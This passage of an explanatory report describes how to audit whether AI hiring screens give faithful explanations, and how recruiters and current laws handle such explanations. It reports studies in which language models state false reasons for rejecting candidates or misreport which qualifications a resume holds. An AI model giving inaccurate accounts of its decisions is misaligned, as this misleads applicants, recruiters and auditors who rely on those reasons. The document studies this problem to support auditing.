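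A failed test is ambiguous too. If two certificates each satisfy a requirement, removing one leaves the score unchanged even though either alone would count toward the score. Written rationales are harder to test because someone must first decide which parts of the resume a phrase like "solid experience" refers to, and that choice can change the result.

Removal tests are weakest at finding what an explanation leaves out. Suppose the scorer deducts 0.10 points for C's name, so that C gets 3.10. Removing the similar employers lowers the score to 0.40, so the comprehensiveness of "employer similarity" is still 2.70. To measure sufficiency, the tester keeps only the employers, which removes the name and its deduction. The score falls to 1.80, a drop of 1.30, compared with 1.40 if there were no deduction. A smaller drop counts as better, so the name penalty slightly improves the result of an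 explanation that omits it. To find the penalty, the tester has to change the name and leave everything else in place.

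## Testing the explanations of a working screening system

An employer, a vendor or an outside auditor can test explanations on a live system without knowing how its scorer works, as long as they can submit altered resumes and see the results. The test has eight steps:

1. Choose the output to explain: the raw score, the displayed grade, the rank, or whether the applicant passes the cut-off.
2. Turn each explanation into predictions about that output.
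3. Write realistic edits that would check the predictions.
4. Score unchanged resumes again to measure noise.
5. Edit the factors that the explanations name.
6. Edit factors that the explanations never name.
7. Compare the changes in score, rank and cut-off result with the noise.
8. Report the results by type of job and group of applicants.

The tester should finish steps 1 to 3 before seeing any results. Otherwise, the tester could easily choose whichever output or edit gives the preferred answer.

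### Turning explanations into predictions

Ul Haq and colleagues define the match score, the fit-or-not label, the rank and the top-$k$ shortlist as separate quantities, although the last three derive from the score. An edit can therefore change the score without changing the other three, as when C loses one matched skill but still ranks first.

These are the predictions that follow from some explanations of the invented ranking:

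| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| "C matches 5 of the 10 required skills" | Removing a matched skill lowers C's score |
| "Skills +0.95, past employers +2.25" (against an empty profile) | Removing the employers lowers C's score by more than removing the skills |
| "C ranks above A because of past employers" | With C's employers, A would overtake C |
| "A lacks Kubernetes" | Adding Kubernetes to A's resume raises A's score |
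| "C has solid experience" | None, until someone decides which lines of the resume it refers to |

Every prediction in the table is correct for the invented scorer, including the one for the list of matched skills, even though that list explains C's first place badly. If a vendor shows the list as the reason for a rank, the tester should derive a prediction about the rank from it.

The results should include a separate count of explanations too vague to yield a prediction. If the tester leaves them out, a vendor could score well by making most of its explanations vague.

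Some explanations can be shown to be wrong without editing a resume. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had language models choose between short profiles of films and people to answer quiz questions, then state what a rejected profile lacked. In a pilot with three models, about 32% of the specific complaints were about a fact that the profile contained. The equivalent check for a resume is to search it for each skill that the screen marks as missing.

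### Edits that change two things at once

Suppose an auditor tests the explanation "C ranks first because of past employers" by deleting C's latest job from the resume. That entry also mentions two of C's five matched skills, so the deletion lowers both $e$, from 0.9 to 0.5, and $k$, from 0.5 to 0.3. C's score falls by 1.60 points. Replacing only the employer's name would lower it by 1.20 points, so the deletion overstates the effect of employers by a third.

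Replacing a detail is usually better than deleting it, because the resume keeps its length and has no unexplained gap. If an auditor can't be sure that two factors affect the score separately, they can change each one alone and then both together. Here, changing the skills alone lowers the score by 0.56 points, changing the employer alone lowers it by 1.20, and changing both lowers it by 1.60. The two separate drops add up to 1.76, which is 0.16 more than the combined drop because of the product term.

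Even changing a name can require other edits and a check that they worked. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues made eight versions of each of 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas, one for each combination of four races and two genders. They changed the name, title and pronouns, and randomly assigned each version one of three similar Texas universities. They also removed details that could contradict these changes, such as a mention of a husband or the location of a job held during college. To check the edits, they asked the language models to state each applicant's race and gender. When the models answered, they gave the intended identity more than 90% of the time in most cases. An auditor can check any edit in a similar way, for instance by confirming that the parser extracted the new employer.

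### Resumes with known differences

An auditor without suitable resumes can generate them. Castleman and colleagues collected 186 job descriptions in 25 categories and, for each, had language models write a resume that met exactly the required qualifications. They then removed one to three required qualifications to make a weaker candidate, or added one to three preferred qualifications to make a stronger candidate, so they knew who was better qualified in every pair. They read 80 pairs and removed four with errors, such as a skill changed only in the summary at the top. They also dropped pairs with unequal qualifications whose texts differed by fewer than 120 characters.

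The table shows how often some of the models picked the better candidate. These are all older models now. The ranges cover resumes written by Claude and by Gemini.

| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% |

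For most models, over 90% of the errors were refusals to choose, not choices of the weaker candidate.

Pairs of resumes that differ by one qualification are the hardest for the scorers but the most useful for testing explanations, because only that qualification can justify the choice. If the only difference is Docker and a model picks the stronger resume but cites leadership, its reason is wrong. Castleman and colleagues built the dataset to test choices, and they read the justifications only informally. In pairs with equally qualified candidates, they found false reasons, such as "better formatting" for resumes with similar formatting, but they didn't count them.

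Roy and colleagues used the same approach for their 210 resumes and came closer to testing a requirement table. They asked models to mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear. All four models reliably detected added qualifications. When three required qualifications were removed from a resume, DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87% of the removals and MiniMax-M3 only 26%. Leftover hints in the text can't explain most of MiniMax's misses, since DeepSeek read the same resumes. MiniMax could therefore produce a requirement table that lists removed qualifications as present, even where their removal lowered the score it gave the resume.

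### Noise and control edits

The same resume can get different scores when a model scores it more than once. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, scored 172,800 combinations of freelancer and project three times each with Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model. Only 2.48% of the combinations got different scores, and those scores never differed by more than one point out of ten. The models in Rastogi's study repeated their original choice in all 1,264 unedited trials. But in the experiment by Ul Haq and colleagues, repeated scoring noticeably changed the shortlists. Testers therefore need to measure this noise on the system they are testing, and on the same output that the explanations are about.

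Roy and colleagues made 20 calls per resume and averaged the scores. If the errors are independent, the random error of the average is about 4.5 times smaller than that of a single score.

Re-scoring doesn't show how much a system reacts to new wording, which almost every edit introduces. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, measured this for 17 occupations. They invented six candidates for each occupation (two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified) and wrote each resume in five forms:

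- a plain list of bullet points
- the same facts with repetitive padding
- paragraphs instead of bullet points
- prose polished by AI
- a damaged layout, like the output of a poor PDF reader

A program rejected any rewritten resume that lost a required fact or gained a skill, and 505 of the 510 passed. Small open models then scored each resume separately, and Chen and Xiao compared the scores in pairs. Rewriting the resumes changed the results of 28.5% to 45.6% of the 1,000 comparisons, depending on the model. The most accurate model, Llama-3.1-8B, correctly ordered 78.1% of the pairs with a known better candidate, but 29.6% of its comparison results changed. For Qwen2.5-7B, the damaged layout changed 47.2% of the results and padding changed 25.2%.

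These rates include pairs that changed between a tie and a winner, so they overstate how often the winner changed. Chen and Xiao don't report how often results change when identical text is scored twice, so some of the changes may be noise. They tested whether scores are stable and didn't test explanations, but an auditor can use the same kinds of rewrites as control edits. If rewording an applicant's work history lowers the rank as often as replacing the employers does, the test hasn't shown that employers matter.

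Rastogi's main experiment shows why controls are necessary. When a model rejected a profile for lacking some fact, Rastogi added a sentence supplying that fact and asked the model again. The controls were to add an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the same profile, and then to add each sentence to another profile that the model hadn't mentioned. If a model rejected candidate A for lacking Kubernetes, a similar resume test would add Kubernetes to A's resume, then add a line about a hobby instead, and then try each addition on candidate B's resume.

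In a test of three models with four options, adding the missing fact changed the choice in 25 cases where adding an irrelevant sentence didn't, and the reverse happened in 7. That suggests the stated reason mattered. But in a version with six options, the irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when added to the rejected profile than to the unmentioned one (36 cases to 9). Apparently, almost any change to the rejected runner-up can affect the choice. A tester who edited only that profile, without an irrelevant sentence for comparison, could mistake this effect for evidence that the explanation was faithful.

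The effect of the missing fact wasn't significant in a second group of three models, and the two kinds of sentence also differed in how naturally they read. Rastogi concludes that nobody yet knows whether the stated reasons caused the original choices.

### An invented audit of 200 resumes

Suppose an auditor selects 200 applicants whose explanations name past employers as the main reason for a high rank. On each resume, the auditor replaces those employers with ones less similar to the hiring firm, scores the edited resume, and pairs it with the original. Everyone else's score stays the same. In a separate test on the same resumes, the auditor changes the home address, which no explanation mentions.

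| Change to the resume | Rank falls | Who passes the cut-off changes |
|---|---|---|
| None, only scored again | 30 (15%) | 10 (5%) |
| Work history reworded | 44 (22%) | 12 (6%) |
| Past employers replaced | 150 (75%) | 64 (32%) |
| Home address changed | 52 (26%) | 24 (12%) |

A sample of 200 gives only an estimate of the rate among all such applicants. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show the uncertainty. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ pairs, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it runs between

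$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For the 75%, the interval is 69% to 80%. For the 12%, it is 8% to 17%.

#### The named factor

The 75% is far above the noise rate of 15% and the 22% for rewording, so past employers clearly affect these applicants' ranks. But this doesn't show that 75% of the explanations are faithful, because some of the 150 ranks would have fallen anyway, through noise or because of the new wording.

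In the 50 pairs where the candidate's rank didn't fall, the score may still have fallen. Suppose it did in 35 of them, but no other candidate was close enough behind to overtake. Employers contributed to those scores, so the explanation is partly right. In the other 15, the score didn't fall, which contradicts the explanation unless noise hid a small drop.

The auditor should also replace the employers of 200 applicants whose explanations name something else. If their ranks fall in 74% of pairs, employers affect everyone's rank about equally. The software could print "past employers" beside any name and pass the test, so the explanation would describe the scorer accurately without distinguishing one applicant from another. If the ranks fall in only 30% of pairs, the explanations identify the applicants whose ranks depend most on their employers.

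#### The unnamed factor

Changing the address altered who passed in 24 pairs, but re-scoring the unchanged resumes altered who passed in 10. The address therefore accounts for roughly 14 of the 24 changes, or 7% of the sample, but the auditor can't tell which 14.

The noise rate has an interval of 3% to 9%, which slightly overlaps the 8% to 17% for the address. The difference could still be real, and the auditor can test it by comparing results resume by resume, since both tests used the same resumes. Suppose 4 results changed both times, 20 changed only with the new address, and 6 changed only on re-scoring. If the address had no effect, each of the 26 results that changed only once would have been equally likely to change in either test. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 6 would then occur about 0.9% of the time, according to the exact McNemar test. This is fairly strong evidence that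 the explanations omit something that affects whose resume gets read.

#### Testing many factors

The evidence is weaker if the address was one of 12 unnamed factors the auditor tested. Even if none of them had an effect, 12 independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 46% of the time ($1 - 0.95^{12}$).

To correct for this with Holm's method, the auditor multiplies the smallest probability by 12, the next smallest by 11, and so on, stopping at the first result of 5% or more. If the address had the smallest probability of the 12, the correction would raise it from 0.9% to about 11%, which is too high to report as a finding. The best next step would be to test the address alone on new resumes.

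Rastogi also made 12 comparisons. The experiment was designed to test the effect of adding the missing fact to a profile the model hadn't mentioned. That comparison had a p-value of 0.035 before correction for multiple comparisons and 0.24 after it. Four others remained significant. An earlier version of the program that extracted the models' choices from their answers would have produced six significant results, because it recorded the rejected option as the model's choice in 17.1% of the answers that could be checked. Auditors who use software to read written rationales should therefore check a sample by hand.

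#### Results by job and group

Suppose the 200 applicants applied for four jobs, 50 for each, and the rank falls in 46, 43, 38 and 23 pairs. The rate is 92% for the first job (interval 81% to 97%) and 46% for the last (33% to 60%). The overall rate of 75% would not show that the explanations are much less reliable for the last job.

Four jobs are also too few to predict the rate for a fifth. The Wilson interval assumes the 200 pairs are independent, but applicants for the same job share a job description and compete in the same pool. Chen and Xiao allowed for this by resampling whole occupations when they calculated their intervals, and they still describe 17 occupations as pilot-scale evidence. Resume style matters too, since the models' accuracy fell by 9 points on average when Castleman and colleagues switched from generated resumes to real ones from Reddit.

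For groups of applicants, the direction of each change matters as much as the number of changes. The 24 changes could be evenly split between gains and losses, or they could be mostly losses for people from one neighbourhood. Small groups allow only weak conclusions. If none of the results change in a group of 20 applicants, the true rate of change could still be as high as 16%.

### Other evidence about the decision basis

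Edits to real applications test an explanation's predictions without revealing everything the scorer uses. Planted rules, randomized profiles and paired resumes can reveal more.

#### Planted rules

A vendor can temporarily replace its scorer with a known formula and leave the explanation software unchanged. If $S = k + 2e + 2ke$ produces the scores, a faithful explanation of C's first place has to mention past employers. The formula should be hard to guess, because a text generator that always credits skills would pass if the formula depended on skills. Plunkett and colleagues drew their weights at random to avoid this problem.

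Passing the test shows only that the software can explain the planted scorer. An attribution method that recovers a formula with two inputs may still fail on a neural network with hundreds. A failure is more informative, because software that misdescribes a simple rule is unlikely to do better with a complicated one. When one model produces both the score and the reasons, the vendor can't replace the scorer alone and would have to plant the rule through training or instructions.

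#### Randomized profiles

Applicants' qualities are often correlated in a real pool, so an analyst who had only the scores of A, B and C might conclude that skills lower an applicant's score.

Randomized profiles avoid this by combining the qualities independently. With skill shares of 0.5 and 0.9 and employer similarities of 0.3 and 0.9, the invented scorer gives four scores:

| | $e = 0.3$ | $e = 0.9$ |
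|---|---|---|
| $k = 0.5$ | 1.40 | 3.20 |
| $k = 0.9$ | 2.04 | 4.32 |

More skills now raise the score by 0.88 points on average, and more similar employers raise it by 2.04.

Hoffmann and colleagues, who work at the freelance marketplace Malt, did this on a large scale. They combined every value of a freelancer's skills, experience, daily rate, reputation, working preferences, past employers, education and name, which produced 10,800 profiles of web developers. They paired each profile with 16 project descriptions and had Gemini rate the probability of hiring from 0 to 10. Then they fitted a weighted sum:

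$$S_{fp} = S_0 + \sum_q a_q\, u_{fq} + \sum_r b_r\, v_{fpr} + \text{error}$$

Here $S_0$ is the score before any adjustments, $u_{fq}$ is a quality of freelancer $f$, such as a degree, and $v_{fpr}$ describes how well the freelancer matches project $p$, for example in skills. The weights $a$ and $b$ show how much each one changes the score, and the error is what the sum fails to explain. The table gives the largest effect of each factor, compared with a strong candidate who matches the project in every way:

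| Difference from the strong candidate | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Too little experience | -2.25 |
| No reputation on the platform | -1.19 |
| Distantly related skills | -0.69 |
| Daily rate above or below the target | -0.52 |
| Prefers remote work for an on-site project | -0.50 |
| Prefers a different number of working days | -0.09 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | -0.06 |
| Different size or industry of past employers | -0.05 at most |
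| Female or Arabic name | Less than 0.01 |

The weighted sum accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, and Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that the model behaves much as if it added up points. But the model could still have important interactions. A weighted sum would explain almost 99% of the variation among the four invented scores, even though skills add 0.64 points when employers are less similar and 1.12 when they are more similar.

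The weights also depend on the task. When the model ranked three freelancers at a time, skills became by far the most important factor, while experience and reputation lost much of their weight. Skills mattered more for writers of search-optimised web content than for developers, and female names lowered the writers' scores on average. Weights estimated for one job or output are therefore a poor standard for judging explanations of another.

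Hoffmann and colleagues also asked Gemini for a justification of up to two sentences, partly because written reasoning can improve answers. But their prompt put the score first, so the written justification couldn't have influenced the score. They quote a few justifications to help interpret the weights but don't test whether the justifications match them. An auditor could run that test with the same data. For example, among freelancers who lack both a reputation and the right skills, faithful justifications should cite the missing reputation at least as often as the missing skills.

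#### Paired resumes

Paired resumes can measure how a detail affects a particular applicant's score, with the real scorer and the rest of the resume unchanged. They test only the details that the tester chose to vary. Gaebler and colleagues found moderate effects of race and gender, but they warn that finding no effect would offer limited reassurance. When they removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of identity, models could still infer race and gender from the remaining text, and the differences in selection rates hardly changed. Even if an explanation omits race and changing the name has no effect, the score could still depend on race through a proxy.

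In this section, only the experiments by Rastogi and by Plunkett and colleagues set out to test explanations, and neither used resumes. The resume studies tested scores and choices, and Roy and colleagues also tested the detection of qualifications. These studies provide edits, controls and estimates of what drove the decisions, but an auditor still has to collect the explanations and compare them with the results.

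### What different levels of access allow

Someone who sees only past decisions, as in many statutory bias audits, can't run the test at all. Beyond that, the options depend on what the vendor provides:

| Access | What the tester can do | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed grades for new resumes | Check whether an edit changes the grade | Effects too small to change a rounded grade |
| Raw scores for new resumes | Run all eight steps, randomized profiles and paired resumes | Whether the parser or the scorer caused a change |
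| Features as well | Check what an edit changed, or change one feature directly | How the model represents and combines them |
| Model internals as well | Compute integrated gradients, randomize the weights, or alter internal states | Often, what a given internal state means |

A tester can learn a lot from scores alone, which were all that Gaebler and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues needed. But the tester needs many scores. Scoring each of Hoffmann and colleagues' combinations three times took 518,400 calls, and few vendors would allow a customer to make that many.

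Features help most when a prediction fails. Suppose the auditor adds Kubernetes to A's resume and the score doesn't change. If the auditor can see only the scores, the explanation "A lacks Kubernetes" looks unfaithful. But the features might show that the skill extractor missed the new line. In that case the scorer never received the skill, and the explanation may be right about the scorer.

A tester with access to a model's internals can separate influences that no edit to the resume text can. Karvonen and Marks, for example, altered the models' representation of race but left the college names in place. Few customers have that access, and internals alone don't show whether the explanation on the recruiter's screen is true, so the tester still has to turn the explanation into predictions.

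### When an update voids the result

The results apply to the whole configuration: the model, the prompt, the parser, the screening rules and the explanation software. Roy and colleagues make the same point about judging whether a screening system is ready for use. A change to any part can invalidate the results, even if the product's name and the model stay the same.

Chen and Xiao changed Gemma-2-2B's results without retraining it. They gave it the same resumes with and without its standard chat format, the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. With the format, the share of pairs in the right order doubled from 28.7% to 57.6%, but the share of comparisons that changed after rewriting also rose, from 36.3% to 45.6%. In products like Dayforce's, the weights can also change as recruiters make new decisions, without any release note.

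An audit should therefore record every version, the prompt and the date. The employer can also keep a fixed set of resumes and regularly regenerate their scores and explanations. If the scores move by more than the measured noise, the audit no longer applies. If only the explanations change, the scorer may be the same, but someone needs to test the new explanations.

Castleman and colleagues recommend using new resumes based on current job descriptions for a full repeat of the audit, because a newer model may have been trained on the old resumes. The set used for monitoring has to stay the same, or the employer couldn't tell whether a change in the results came from the system or the resumes.

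## How recruiters use explanations and what the law requires

An unfaithful explanation would do less harm if recruiters noticed it. They can rarely check it against the scorer, but they might see that it doesn't fit the resume or the ranking. The harm also depends on whether recruiters use explanations at all. A recruiter may pick a candidate because of the explanation next to their name, or because they are at the top of the list. Three experiments help separate these effects.

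### HR managers liked explanations but often misread them

Kalff and Simbeck, in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, started from a dashboard that a software vendor advertises. It ranked a candidate first with an A grade, although candidates further down matched more of the skills, and nothing on the screen explained why. They built a mock-up of it and showed it to 410 HR managers based in Germany. Each manager first saw a version without explanations and then, at random, one of three versions with them:

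- **Important features:** a few words per candidate, such as "work experience" or "expected salary".
- **What if:** a change that would affect the rank, such as asking for a salary below €53,000.
- **Ranking criteria:** general rules, such as more than five years of experience.

The managers rated each version on qualities such as trustworthiness and usefulness. All three kinds of explanation raised the average rating by 0.2 to 0.3 points, from around 3. The managers also answered "yes", "no" or "you can't tell" to five factual statements about each screen, such as that the person in second place had more suitable skills. The table shows the average number of correct answers before and after the explanations appeared, with statistically significant changes in bold. The managers rated their own AI literacy.

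| Explanation | Low AI literacy | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | **1.98 → 3.35** |
| What if | **2.93 → 2.36** | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | **2.73 → 2.17** | **2.68 → 2.20** | **2.48 → 2.04** |

Guessing at random would give 1.67 correct answers, so managers who saw the ranking criteria did only slightly better than chance. Some of the one large improvement is probably regression to the mean, because that group started unusually low, at 1.98, while managers with the same level of AI literacy in the other two groups got 2.29 and 2.48 on the identical screen. Everyone also saw the plain version first, so practice or fatigue may have affected the second set of answers.

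The mock-up had no scorer behind it, so its explanations were neither faithful nor unfaithful, and the experiment can't show whether HR managers detect false reasons. But it does show that explanations can make people more confident in a screen without helping them understand it, and someone who misreads a screen would have trouble noticing that a reason on it is wrong.

### Shuffled weights made little difference

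*Creating Healthy Friction* (Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev, 2024) came closer to testing faithfulness. The participants were ten job seekers, ten company representatives and ten recruiters. Each chose the best of five jobs or candidates for an invented person or company. A neural network had scored the matches, and the screen explained each match with a graph, a bar chart and text written by ChatGPT. All three drew on the network's attention weights, which indicate how much importance the network gave each fact.

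Participants chose twice from the same five options. They saw the network's own weights in one round and randomised weights in the other, and the order of the rounds was random.

| Average result | Random weights | Real weights |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the choice (0 to 3) | 1.33 | 1.03 |
| Time taken (seconds) | 366 | 330 |
| Transparency (1 to 10) | 7.12 | 7.43 |
| Usefulness (1 to 10) | 6.65 | 7.02 |
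| Trust (1 to 10) | 6.36 | 6.65 |

None of the differences was statistically significant in any of the three groups, and only seven people changed their choice between rounds. Schellingerhout (2024) later summarized this result in *Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems*, writing that users' opinion of the system "barely changed", even when the explanation was "nonsensical".

The random explanations used the same facts as the real ones and changed only their importance, so "nonsensical" is too strong. They were unfaithful in the same way as a display that labels the invented scorer "skills 70%, employers 30%". In the written explanations, which recruiters and job seekers preferred, the change could be as small as replacing "very important" with "somewhat important". Many participants used the text as a summary of the candidate and then weighed the facts themselves. Some described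 relevant work experience as the main basis for the network's output even when the random weights gave it below-average importance.

Wrong weights may do little to mislead a recruiter who reads explanations this way. They harm people who need to know what raises the score, such as an auditor looking for a proxy or an applicant deciding which skill to learn.

Participants made slightly worse choices with the real weights. The difference could easily be chance, but their comments suggest a possible cause. One participant favoured the wrong candidate because the graph showed a thicker line to that person. The network made many mistakes, and a faithful explanation of a mistake can lead people to repeat it.

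The study is too small to rule out modest effects. Its statistical test also treated the two rounds as if different people had taken part in each, which makes small differences harder to detect. Nobody tested whether the attention weights were faithful, so the study may have compared random explanations with ones that were only partly accurate.

### People followed recommendations that came without reasons

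Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI*, varied the recommendations instead. They recruited participants online in the United States and analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 of them, covering 16 occupations. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five resumes and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates had similar qualifications, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Of the four, two were White and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, as their names and memberships indicated.

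Participants first chose without AI and then with simulated AI recommendations, which were neutral or favoured one racial group. These are the results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager:

| Recommendations | Share favouring White candidates | Chance that a participant chose more White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
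| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, people reproduced its preferences almost exactly. Having a low opinion of the AI gave them limited protection from its bias. Even among participants who thought little of the recommendations, severe bias towards the other group made a preference for White candidates in high-status jobs 44.6% less likely.

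Participants saw the AI's recommendations without explanations, so persuasive reasons can't account for the effect. However, the experiment made it easy to follow the AI, because the four main candidates were about equally good, time was short, and participants lost nothing by using the recommendation to break a tie. Recruiters might resist more if the AI preferred a visibly weaker candidate.

In practice, recruiters see a ranking with reasons beside it, but none of the three experiments kept the ranking fixed while varying how faithful the reasons were. An experiment could do this by putting candidate C first on every screen and showing some recruiters no reason, some "similar past employers", and others "matches 5 of 10 required skills". If all three groups chose C equally often, recruiters would be responding to C's position rather than to the reasons. If recruiters shown the skills explanation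 chose C more often, an unfaithful reason would have persuaded some of them. The experimenter could then ask the recruiters what raises a candidate's score and see how many had been misled.

### What each law asks for

Legislators often rely on human review as a safeguard, but that safeguard looks weaker if reviewers follow recommendations this closely. Explanations could help reviewers or applicants challenge a score, but only if the explanations are true. None of the four laws in the table or the rulings below requires an employer or vendor to provide evidence that an explanation matches the model.

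| Law | What it provides | Must it describe the scorer faithfully? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | An explanation of how an automated decision used a person's data | Yes in principle, but with no set test |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Not expressly |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | A published comparison of groups and a notice to candidates | No individual explanation required |
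| US Fair Credit Reporting Act, if it applies | A copy of the report and a chance to dispute it | No explanation of the model required |

#### The GDPR and the Austrian credit case

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The information she later received indicated that her credit was good, despite the refusal. The Austrian court hearing her case therefore asked, among other things, whether people must get enough information to check that the decision was really based on the reasons disclosed.

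The Court ruled that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. Because of the word "actually", this rule comes closest of these rules to requiring faithfulness. A plausible account of how such decisions are usually made would not be enough. The explanation must also be intelligible, so a complicated formula would not be enough either. The Court suggested that the company could meet the requirement by telling people to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

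For candidate A, such an explanation might read, "With past employers as similar to ours as B's, you would have ranked second. With all the required skills, you would still have ranked last." Both statements are true of the invented scorer, and an auditor could check them by scoring two edited resumes. The Court didn't require such a check, and it didn't guarantee that people would understand the explanation. In Kalff and Simbeck's experiment, the "what if" version didn't improve HR managers' understanding, though applicants may find statements about their own data easier to understand.

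If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An expert could then compare the explanation with the model, but the ruling doesn't prescribe a method or a level of accuracy.

The right is clearest for decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21), the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company draws strongly on it. An applicant could therefore argue that a resume score is an automated decision if the recruiter almost always follows it, even if the employer says the recruiter makes the final decision. Participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues followed recommendations in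 much this way.

#### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision based on such software can ask the employer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the person believes the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right applies even when a human takes part in the decision, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only fully automated decisions.

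This right covers the employer's decision as well as the scorer's output, so an employer might truthfully write that the software ranked A third and the recruiter interviewed only the top two. That explains the software's role but not why A ranked third. To explain the ranking, most employers would have to pass on the vendor's explanation, which Article 86 doesn't require them to test. A false explanation arguably isn't "meaningful", but courts haven't yet settled what that word means here.

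The 2026 Digital Omnibus, an EU law that amended the AI Act, postponed the high-risk rules for hiring systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The National Law Review reported in July that the change was in force. Article 86 depends on those rules to determine which systems are high-risk, so in practice it should start to help job applicants in December 2027.

#### Local Law 144 and the repealed Colorado act

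New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools no more than a year before their use. For a tool that scores people, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, then divides it by the share in the highest-scoring group:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{group's scoring rate}}{\text{highest group's scoring rate}}$$

If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio for women is 0.67. For a tool that selects people, the auditor uses selection rates instead. The calculation covers sex, race and ethnicity, and their combinations. It can reveal a disparity but not its cause, and it doesn't examine the explanations that recruiters see.

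The law also requires employers to notify candidates of the job qualifications and characteristics that the tool uses. A notice listing "skills and past employers" would be accurate for the invented scorer, but readers couldn't tell from it that past employers matter more than skills for C. The audit doesn't check the notice against the model either.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone further by requiring a statement of the principal reasons for an adverse decision, including how the AI contributed, but it never took effect. National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that a federal court paused enforcement of the act in April, after Elon Musk's xAI sued, and that the state replaced it in May with more limited requirements. Colorado began work on detailed rules in August.

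### The Eightfold lawsuit

Two rejected applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold in a California state court on January 20, 2026. Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire* stresses that they allege secrecy, not bias. Their complaint alleges that Eightfold collected data from social media and other sources, scored applicants, and never gave them a copy or a chance to correct errors. They argue that this breaks the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a 1970 federal law on reports about consumers, and a similar California law.

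Eightfold denies the allegations. Its spokesperson Kurt Foeller said the company doesn't "scrape social media and the like" and uses only information from candidates or its customers (quoted in Jacobs, *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*). Eightfold also argues that it makes software for employers' internal use and isn't a consumer reporting agency (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026).

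The case against Eightfold is now in federal court, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). Eightfold's motion to dismiss has been ready for a decision since July 9. The judge cancelled an August hearing, choosing to decide the motion on the written arguments, and had not ruled when Mondaq's *Your Adverse-Action Workflow Starts Too Late* appeared. The court has made no findings, and the reports of the case mention no order requiring Eightfold to disclose how its model works.

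If a match score is a consumer report, employers must get an applicant's permission to obtain it, and must give the applicant a copy and time to respond before rejecting them because of it. The copy could expose errors in the data, such as a licence missing from a garbled resume, and the applicant could ask for a correction. But an applicant could confirm every fact in the report and still not learn which ones produced the score.

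The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had supported the plaintiffs' general theory in 2024, when it issued guidance that hiring scores were likely to be consumer reports. It withdrew the guidance under the Trump administration.

The law can require explanations to be faithful, as American lending rules do. The official commentary on Regulation B requires a lender's reasons for refusing a loan to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It doesn't specify which attribution method or test the lender should use, and Shanklin and colleagues showed that this choice can change the reasons. Neither the FCRA nor Local Law 144 imposes an equivalent duty on anyone who rejects a job applicant.

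### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023. He alleges that he was turned down for more than 100 jobs after applying through its software, and that one rejection came less than an hour after he applied at night. He and three other named plaintiffs allege discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability. The case covers Candidate Skills Match, HiredScore's Spotlight tool, and Fetch, which searches for earlier applicants who might suit a new job.

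According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the plaintiffs contend that the tools learn from past hiring and apply the same logic across employers. Their main theory is disparate impact, which requires them to show that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, but not that anyone intended the harm. Workday replies that its technology considers only job qualifications, not characteristics such as race or age, and that it rigorously tests its products for bias, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*. The company adds that most customers have never used the skills-matching feature.

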